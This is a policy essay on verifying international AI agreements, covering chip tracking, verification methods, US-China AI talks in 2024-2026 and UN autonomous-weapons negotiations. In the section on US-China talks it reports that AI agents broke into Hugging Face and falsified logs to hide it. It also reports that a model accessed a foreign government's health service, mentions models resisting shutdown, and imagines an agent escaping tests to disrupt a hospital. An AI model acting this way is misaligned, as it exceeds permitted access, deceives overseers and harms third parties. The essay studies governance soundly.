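Outsiders can also follow the chips from the factory, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Using public sources, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It could identify the buildings that house just 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several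 smaller data centres can increasingly work together as one.

Finding the chips does not show what they are used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the company running the computers cooperated. Nobody can tell an AI training run from a climate simulation by power use alone.

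A government that promises to test models before release can publish a test report, but outsiders also need to know that the tested model is the one the company released. They can question a public chatbot themselves, which shows how it behaves but not how the company trained it, and they would miss any model kept secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. Even an honest test may miss a danger, because researchers are still learning how to design good tests.

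A promise to report serious incidents is harder to check. A government that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding one, and other governments learn which only if the damage spreads or somebody talks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a failure to report can be evidence, because a government should normally discover a breach on its own territory before foreigners do. If foreigners find it first, the government may have been complicit. But the company may also have hidden the breach from its own government.

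Human control of weapons is the hardest commitment to check, because the same system can run with or without a person's approval. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. A drone that waits for its operator's approval may have the same body, sensors and chips as one that does not, so an inspector could at most find out how the drone was set on the day of the inspection.

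Nuclear inspectors had an easier job in this respect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors under the INF Treaty used a detector to distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they emitted. Trained experts could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and an officer's approval cannot be measured this way.

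A very fast reaction might suggest that nobody approved a particular shot, but an officer might have approved the whole engagement beforehand. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding leaves unclear whether that would be enough. Counting chips would not help much either, since a narrow military task may need only a small system.

### The proposals for checking

Baker and colleagues make the fullest recent proposal, in a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Governments would confidentially declare their large clusters of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to check that the declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, that nobody was using the known chips for anything else, and that no large clusters were missing from the list. A government that wanted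 to cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check works.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and think that a complete version of any one of them could do the whole job.

| Layer | What it would measure | Access it needs | How ready it is, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Traces of the work each chip has done | Trusted features in the other side's chips, some of which may need replacing | Basic versions are common, but none is secure enough |
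| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices in the data centre that both sides have examined | Needs development; may fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Physical signs such as power use, for comparison with the declared work | Sensors in the data centre and a separate computer that both sides trust | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Private contact with employees | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
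| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts fit the declarations | Permission to question employees | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepts and hacking reveal | Possibly no permission | Long in use; effect uncertain, and third parties find it hard to check |

The layers of verification that depend on people are the closest to ready because they need no new or complex technology. Large AI projects employ hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. To protect them, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors have secured. If all visits were the same length, nobody could use the length to tell who had talked. It is unclear whether this would work against a state that chose only loyal people and told each of them very little.

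Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical methods need years of research. They argue that access can often make up for missing technology, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, is a precedent for such access. It led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which also assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are.

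The 2026 assessments are more cautious. Ansari rated 20 methods and found that physical inspection and rough monitoring of power use were ready. The methods a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, were among the least developed. He cites an estimate that such chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

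Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that more thought had gone into monitoring known data centres than into finding unknown ones. They expect unknown data centres to become harder to find because, as developers discover more efficient methods, a dangerous model will need fewer chips and so a smaller building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of what a declared cluster has done, but it does not cover how to find undeclared ones.

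This work mostly concerns chips, models and data. It might one day let China check which model an American military data centre had trained, but not whether an officer had approved the model's recommendations.

### From a warning sign to an accusation

A method that sometimes flags innocent governments may still be useful, depending on what the challenger does with a flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 governments break a promise, and that a method detects 60 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 120 violators and 80 innocent governments, so a flagged government has a 60 percent chance of being a violator. If the method wrongly flags only 2 percent, it flags 16 innocent governments and the chance rises to about 88 percent.

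A 60 percent chance that a suspicion is correct justifies a private query. If the suspicion is wrong, the other government can explain itself and little harm follows. A public accusation on the same evidence would be reckless, because four in ten such accusations would be false. American officials learned from the *Yinhe* affair how much damage a single false accusation can do. An 88 percent chance could support a public accusation, preferably after a private query had produced no good answer, but about one accusation in eight would still be wrong.

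How likely a violation must be to justify a challenge depends on how much harm a mistaken challenge does compared with the good a correct one does. If a false public accusation does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, the challenger should accuse only when the chance of a violation is above five in six, or about 83 percent. If a mistaken private query does half as much harm as a justified one does good, a chance above one in three is enough.

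A challenger can also combine two methods. The table assumes that both have the weaker method's error rates and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Violators flagged, of 200 | Compliers flagged, of 800 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, 10% false flags | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| One method, 2% false flags | 120 | 16 | 88% |
| Either of two methods | 168 | 152 | 52.5% |
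| Both methods | 72 | 8 | 90% |

A government that uses two methods to check another's compliance could ask questions privately when either method indicates a possible violation, and accuse publicly only when both do. Agreement between two mediocre methods would support an accusation about as well as one very good method, but not if both relied on the same satellite photographs, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

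Going public only when both methods agree protects innocent governments, but it weakens deterrence. A challenger that follows this rule will catch 36 percent of violations, far below the detection threshold *d* of 62.5 percent at which the government in the earlier example stopped cheating.

The result also depends on how common violations are. If only 5 percent of governments cheat, a government flagged by even the better method has only about a 61 percent chance of cheating. Rivals tend to assume the worst of each other, so Chinese and American officials could look at the same satellite image and reach different conclusions. Governments that are not flagged may also be cheating. With the weaker method, 80 of the 800 governments not flagged are cheating, so a clean result only lowers the probability from 20 percent to 10.

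Baker and colleagues recommend several steps between a query and a penalty. The challenger could investigate the suspicious site more closely, ask for more intrusive checks or, in an extreme case, demand that the other side switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Real governments would also struggle to do the sums above because, as Ansari points out, nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

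### Evidence that a government cannot show

Even a government that is sure of a violation may have trouble convincing others. If it publishes its evidence, the violator may work out the source and block it, but if it keeps the evidence secret, others have little reason to believe the accusation. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), call this the disclosure dilemma. Leaving out the sensitive details does not solve it, because those details often make the accusation credible. The American accusation over the 9M729 missile was less convincing because it left out such details.

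During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from the photographs that they were being watched, so they dug up the graves and scattered the remains. Kennedy won support by publishing photographs of the missiles in Cuba, but the CIA complained in a memo the next year that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", as Carnegie and Carson recount in an earlier draft. Publication does less harm when the violator already knows about the source or cannot do anything about it.

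This again makes data centres the easier subject. Governments already know that satellites photograph large buildings, and the owner of a data centre cannot move it. Evidence that officers were letting software make their decisions would more likely come from an informant or an intercepted message. If the United States published that evidence, China could arrest the informant or change its communications.

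The challenger can share the evidence with a few allies instead. Allies with good intelligence services may be able to confirm it, as the Dutch said they had done with the Russian missile. If they do, the accusation no longer depends on one government's word. A government on good terms with the violator would be a more persuasive witness, but is also the most likely to warn the violator.

A trusted third body could receive the evidence, examine it in secret and publish only its conclusions. The United States at first withheld intelligence from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect such material, American officials shared enough to help it indict senior leaders, including the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson calculate that almost half of international organisations have procedures for keeping information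 confidential.

Such a body has to earn a reputation for keeping secrets. It also depends on the evidence governments choose to give it, so a country with good intelligence can report its rivals and say nothing about its friends. If only American agencies supplied evidence about AI, the body would investigate mainly China and Russia, and China would have good reason to call it biased. The body would need evidence from several rival governments, or inspectors of its own.

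Commercial data avoids the problem because the challenger has no secret source to protect. FireEye provided such data after the 2015 agreement on cyber theft. For AI, Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company documents, all of which a Chinese or American diplomat could show to anyone. These records can support a complaint about an undeclared data centre, but they reveal very little about what happens inside it and nothing about a command post.

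### Inspection and espionage

Inspectors could see much more than satellites, but governments may refuse to let them in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals rarely agree not to build weapons, when they could often reach the same balance more cheaply that way. The main reason, they argue, is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions, so a government may reject inspections even if it intends to keep its promise.

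Better technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve monitoring, but that the information they gather may also give the monitoring side a military advantage. The danger is greater when a technology has many uses. An inspector who enters a shipyard to count battleships will also see the other ships there, and a visitor to a data centre may learn about commercial secrets or intelligence work that the agreement does not cover.

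According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally strong and vulnerable. A government that thinks winning the AI race could give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept any restraint, with or without inspectors.

Engineers have tried to make inspections reveal less. With a technique called confidential computing, the inspected side supplies an encrypted model and the inspectors supply a test. A chip runs the test and reports only whether the model passed, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues also propose a small computer cluster that both sides guard. It can take in large amounts of data but send out only a short answer.

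Both sides would have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that if rivals cannot agree on one design, each could supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

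In principle, these techniques are a good answer to Coe and Vaynman, because they let inspectors check what they need to without learning more than that. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Still, governments do not always insist on complete secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an enemy target them.

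The techniques are less useful for checking that humans control weapons. Inspectors would need to know how, and how quickly, an army makes decisions, which is just what an enemy would want to know. The army's command system would also have to include a device that its rival had helped design, and few generals would agree to that.

It might be easier to check old decisions than current ones. Each government could keep a record of who approved an operation, what information that person had and how long the decision took. It could give the other side, or a third body, a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them. If a dispute arose a year or two later, when the operation was less sensitive, the third body could ask to read the record and compare it with the code. If they matched, it would know that nobody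 had changed the record since, but it would still have to judge whether the record was accurate when it was written.

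## The AI understandings between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to keep records of this kind or to check each other's AI work in any other way. Since May 2024 they have held one formal round of AI talks and reached several understandings. They describe some of these understandings differently, so it is hard to say what would count as either government breaking its word.

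### What each side said

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent staff from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the staffing, because the delegates were generalists with neither technical knowledge nor authority over advanced models. But the new administration might have dropped the talks whoever the delegates were, because they were Biden's project.

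Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Asia Society still called that statement the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries after the next summit on the subject, in May 2026.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes the result of the May summit as an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails". The official announcements did not go that far. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), the minister listed planned exchanges in areas from military relations to tourism but did not mention AI. Bessent spoke publicly of an AI dialogue, and The Standard reported that the Chinese ministry confirmed it four days after the briefing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman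 on promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, a broader aim than guardrails. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed the same mismatch in the two governments' accounts of the whole summit.

By July the two governments were planning the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media attributed the American interest to fear of losing the AI race. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

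Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed it and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry still called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

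In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing.

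| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risk and safety | First meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An AI dialogue, in Bessent's remarks | A dialogue on AI, with development as well as governance in view |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
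| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human, in Bessent's remarks | AI always under human control, with no mention of armed forces |

The Straits Times reported that, in the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also gave a narrower version of it, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved the start of an air campaign would satisfy this version even if software chose every target afterwards.

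In Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi speaks of human control over AI in general, including civilian AI. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. No written statement contains the military promise, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that a day after the meeting the American government had not published any account of the talks.

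Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a promise. The Chinese government seems to have neither confirmed nor denied his version. It has little reason to do either, since by staying silent it can take some credit for the promise without accepting a definition of it. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

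It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. VOA expected the next round around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but the governments had announced no separate date two days before the leaders met. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by the end of the month. If the governments count the leaders' conversation as the November round, it can hardly have settled what an incident is, because Trump and Xi also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. By contrast, a new Board of Trade from the same series of summits met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

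### Pressure that asked for nothing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to the advanced AI chips they had been renting in overseas data centres. This could hurt them badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. So Bessent, who leads the AI talks, also runs a department that helped create the strongest American leverage.

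He did not connect the two, and after Shenzhen he said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Nobody in the American government appears to have offered to relax the chip rule if China kept an AI promise, or threatened to tighten it if China did not. The rule's timing suggests other motives, since it followed Republican losses in the midterm elections and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy.

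Bessent also said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models. He used the charge to argue that American companies should keep their lead. He did not accuse China of breaking a commitment or ask it to do anything, so this was not really a public challenge. Earlier in the year, the American government had used export rules to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because it feared that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. The ban had a safety purpose, but it required nothing of China either.

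The Americans did not tie concessions to AI promises either. Around the May summit they cleared sales of H200 chips to about ten major customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists treat this easing, and China's suspension of its own curbs on critical minerals, as part of a general effort to calm relations.

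China did accuse the United States of breaking its word on trade. Its commerce ministry said the chip rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. On 24 November it nevertheless extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was showing some patience. China had complained in public but held back a penalty and given Trump the chance to blame his own officials, which is more care than either government has yet taken with an AI safety promise.

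There is a case for keeping chips out of the AI talks. If every export dispute shut down the incident channel, the two governments would lose it when they most needed it. Selling chips in return for a promise about command posts would also be a bad bargain, because the Americans could not check whether China kept the promise. But a penalty that stays in place whatever China does gives it no reason to keep its word. In 2015, by contrast, China made a promise about commercial hacking when doing so would let it avoid sanctions.

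### The same tests for both governments

A Chinese official would have plenty of reasons to doubt the American promise. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. In the same week, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should make its own rules. Neither broke a commitment, because he had never promised to regulate AI companies. But his views make him less likely to force a company to report an accident.

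American companies have also lost control of their own AI systems. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A month earlier, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Both incidents happened before the United States and China agreed on the incident channel, so neither broke a promise to China. But the Australian incident shows that an American company's software can enter a foreign government's computers without anyone deciding that it should.

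It is unclear who in Washington would deal with such a company. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand advanced models have little power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing, but it cannot stop a release and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

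An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. This arrangement is also voluntary, and it mainly concerns hacking. The longest-running classified tests are at the Department of Energy, whose nuclear security staff have examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. None of these offices has clear responsibility for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, or for discussing the question with China.

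China's government has a similar gap, though it can compel companies to do more. Developers must register generative AI services with the cyberspace regulator, which requires security assessments. But no Chinese agency specialises in the dangers of the most advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the nearest counterpart to CAISI, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks abroad but cannot direct the ministries that supervise AI companies, let alone the army.

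Another weakness of the Shenzhen understanding is that Bessent and He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, are economic officials with no control over the armed forces that the promise concerns.

Neither government can be confident that the other's policy will last. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has only two years left in office. Xi will probably stay longer, since most observers expect him to win a fourth term in 2027. But he is still purging senior officials, so those who learn to use the channel may lose their jobs.

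### How a challenger's record affects its complaint

If the American government publicly accused a Chinese company of letting an agent break into an American network, China's foreign ministry would probably bring up Hugging Face within hours, much as Soviet officials used to bring up the radar at Thule. Other governments, including Australia's, might ask why the United States had not controlled its own companies first. Terman and Voeten's results suggest that such doubts have only a modest effect.

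A challenger's complaint can be true even if its own record is bad, and a bad record can even help a challenger that has been open about it. American officials, for example, could ask China to publish the same kind of information that OpenAI had published about its own failures. They would be in a stronger position if the American government had also investigated those failures and said what it had changed as a result.

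China has a different problem. Its leaders call for human control of AI at meeting after meeting, but outsiders know too little about Chinese AI companies to tell whether accidents there are rare or hidden. A Chinese complaint about an American escape would be more credible if China had already reported an escape of its own through the incident channel.

Leverage depends much less on the challenger's record. A threat to withhold chips hurts about as much when the government making it is hypocritical, so a government with a poor record has to rely more on leverage. But leverage cannot persuade a third government that the complaint is fair.

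### What the talks could achieve

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before the May summit. The paper advises the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing, and it gives two historical warnings. When Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building freely, the other members had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects a promise about AI to be just as risky, because AI models have no measurable equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

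The naval example is less clear-cut than R Street suggests, since the United States also exceeded some of the limits. More importantly, the argument applies to promises that restrict what a country may build, but a written rule that each side must report a serious escape within three days would not slow an American developer down. If China ignored the rule, the Americans would have given away only the information in their own reports. They would also have a text to hold China to, which they lacked for years in the dispute over missile exports.

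In effect, both governments have followed R Street's advice, since neither has signed any binding limit on AI. R Street also objects to Bessent's role because it thinks a finance ministry should not set technical norms. That objection is reasonable about testing, and Asia Society doubts that his small staff can coordinate the other agencies. But Bessent has the president's confidence and some influence over chip policy, so he can offer China more than a technical agency could.

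The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against developing superintelligence, is more hopeful about China. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures to prevent a loss of control. In September a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might evolve in ways humans could not anticipate or control, and discussed industry reports of models resisting shutdown.

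MIRI chose encouraging statements, and several of them come from scientists who cannot commit their government. The standards document is probably better evidence than the speeches, because it addresses risks that Chinese developers are supposed to manage. But a government can worry sincerely about AI and still refuse to let foreigners check what it does. China also prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations and in a new organisation that it wants to host in Shanghai. The Americans could easily test the signals by proposing a definition of a reportable incident and seeing how China responds.

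Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, expects safety to rest on self-interest. Even without a treaty, both governments have reasons to stop a company from losing control of a model, or a terrorist from using one to make a weapon. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread. Self-interest is less reliable when the damage happens abroad. If a company's software shuts down a foreign hospital, the company and its government may both lose more by admitting it than by keeping quiet.

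It also matters whose interests a government considers. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the state censors criticism and has dismantled most of the organisations that could turn private worries into public pressure. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a proposed national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

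A Chinese leader who broke an AI promise would therefore hear little open criticism at home, while an American president would hear more. In late November a Democratic member of Congress was already demanding a pause in advanced AI development. The lack of opposition also lets the Chinese government act quickly once it decides to, for example against chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Wang adds that Chinese leaders consider ideological control a core part of AI safety. The two sides could agree to report "safety incidents" and mean different things, since Beijing might count a chatbot discussing Tiananmen as one.

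Most of the analysts VOA consulted expect an alert system and little more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim for November was to start discussing how each country sees the risks.

Analysts differ on which incidents the alerts would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested sending an alert when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. The Australian one would probably have met neither,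 because it happened in a third country and did no known harm.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, but in the first hours the victim may not know which has occurred. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, fears that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack, because the two sides share no criteria for notifying each other and no understanding of how to respond.

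### An incident that nobody reports

Suppose an autonomous agent that an American company is testing gets out of the test network and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital has to cancel its operations for a day. The company notices, shuts the agent down and tells nobody. In real tests, OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

Chinese investigators trace the intruder to rented servers in Singapore and from there, with less certainty, to the United States. They cannot tell whether it came from a failed test or an American intelligence operation. An early American warning would have answered that question, but the American government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. As Triolo points out, both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents.

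China begins with a private query through the incident channel. Its officials name the hospital, the time and the network addresses, ask whether an American company was running an agent there, and avoid the word "attack". They need someone to call, but neither government has said publicly who staffs the channel or what that person has to do with a message. In Washington, Bessent's office, CAISI, the NSA and the White House's cyber office could all claim the job, or each assume that another had taken it.

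China also needs to set a deadline, and preferably two. The Americans might have a day to say whether the agent was still running and whether their government was behind it, and two weeks to explain what had happened. The two governments have announced no deadlines. Agreeing on some now, for all incidents, would make a reminder routine. A deadline that China invented during the affair would look like an ultimatum, and the Americans would lose face by meeting it.

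A badly run channel also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think an accident and a secret American operation equally likely, and that the Americans would answer on time only 30 percent of the time if they were hiding an operation. If the channel is well run and the Americans answer on time after 90 percent of accidents, silence raises the probability of a secret operation from 50 to 87.5 percent. If nobody in Washington is clearly responsible for answering, and the Americans answer on time after only 40 percent of accidents, silence raises it to just 54 percent. Chinese officials could mistake the badly run channel for a well-run one and take confusion in Washington for guilt.

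If the Americans replied that they knew of no such incident, China would have to share some evidence. It could hand over the addresses, the times and a sample of the agent's commands without revealing how it monitors its networks. The Americans would then have to get the company's logs, which might reveal how its model works. The voluntary arrangements with AI companies would not oblige the company to hand them over.

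The logs could also be false, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. Investigators would have to compare them with the hospital's own records, and preferably with those of the server company in Singapore. The Singaporean government could confirm the route without taking sides on who was to blame. These checks would require specialists from both countries who were allowed to work together, and rules on who could see the material and what else they could use it for. The two governments have not named the specialists or published the rules. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

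If the Americans still give no proper answer, China goes public. A useful statement would list the dates of the private requests, describe the evidence China had already shared, and make one specific demand, such as access to the logs. Unless China could prove an American attack, the statement would refer only to an agent that appeared to come from an American company.

But China could not quote a promise that the United States had broken. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither has publicly accepted a duty to use it. American officials could reply that they had wanted to be able to send alerts and had never promised to send one every time.

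China would also need a penalty to back up its demand. If it restricted gallium exports again, the Americans would probably see that as another move in the dispute over chips. If it stopped sending its own alerts, it would damage the channel it was trying to make the Americans use. It could instead ask other governments to make the company report incidents as a condition of selling to their hospitals, a penalty the company could avoid by reporting what had happened.

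If a Chinese company's agent disrupted an American hospital, events would probably move faster. Staff or patients might tell reporters the same day, leaving the American government only a few hours to complain in private. The Chinese government could probably make the company hand over its logs sooner than the American government could in the first case. But the foreign ministry official who took the call might be among the last to see them, and if he gave no answer, Chinese journalists probably wouldn't ask him why.

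## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations: moral appeals under a consensus rule

In the hospital example above, China could not quote an American promise because the United States had never made one. A government has to make a commitment before others can hold it to one, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons are the largest attempt to win a commitment on military AI through moral appeals and the support of many countries. Governments have held these talks in Geneva since 2014. Early on 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they agreed to spend two more years drafting an international text, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

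A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years. Its provisional definition, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A drone that finds and strikes a vehicle on its own would count, but one that waits for an operator to approve the strike would not. Activists say armed drones have already attacked on their own in some conflicts, though armies do not yet use such drones widely, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

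### A forum where everyone must agree

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that only ten parties have serious doubts about a text, and that each has a 90 percent chance of dropping them. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35 percent. In practice, governments watch one another, which can make agreement more likely if the last objector dislikes being alone, or less likely if two objectors make it easier for each other to hold out.

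One reason for the consensus rule is that it keeps the countries developing autonomous weapons in the talks. Diplomats at the previous review conference, in 2021, warned that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries without the weapons signed it and the countries developing them did not (Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021)). But the rule also lets the countries developing the weapons limit what the talks can agree on.

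| Date | Task the governments agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | To consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures, in ten days of meetings | Whether to write any new rules |
| November 2023 | To "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | The nature of the instrument |
| November 2026 | To "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years | Whether it will be legally binding |

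The 2021 wording comes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), and the 2023 wording from the United Nations (2025). Each task is a little closer to a treaty than the one before. The experts finished the second task on 4 September 2026, when they adopted their final report by consensus.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the November conference with a proposal to start negotiating a rule book. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference dropped it (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international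 'killer robots' pact*).

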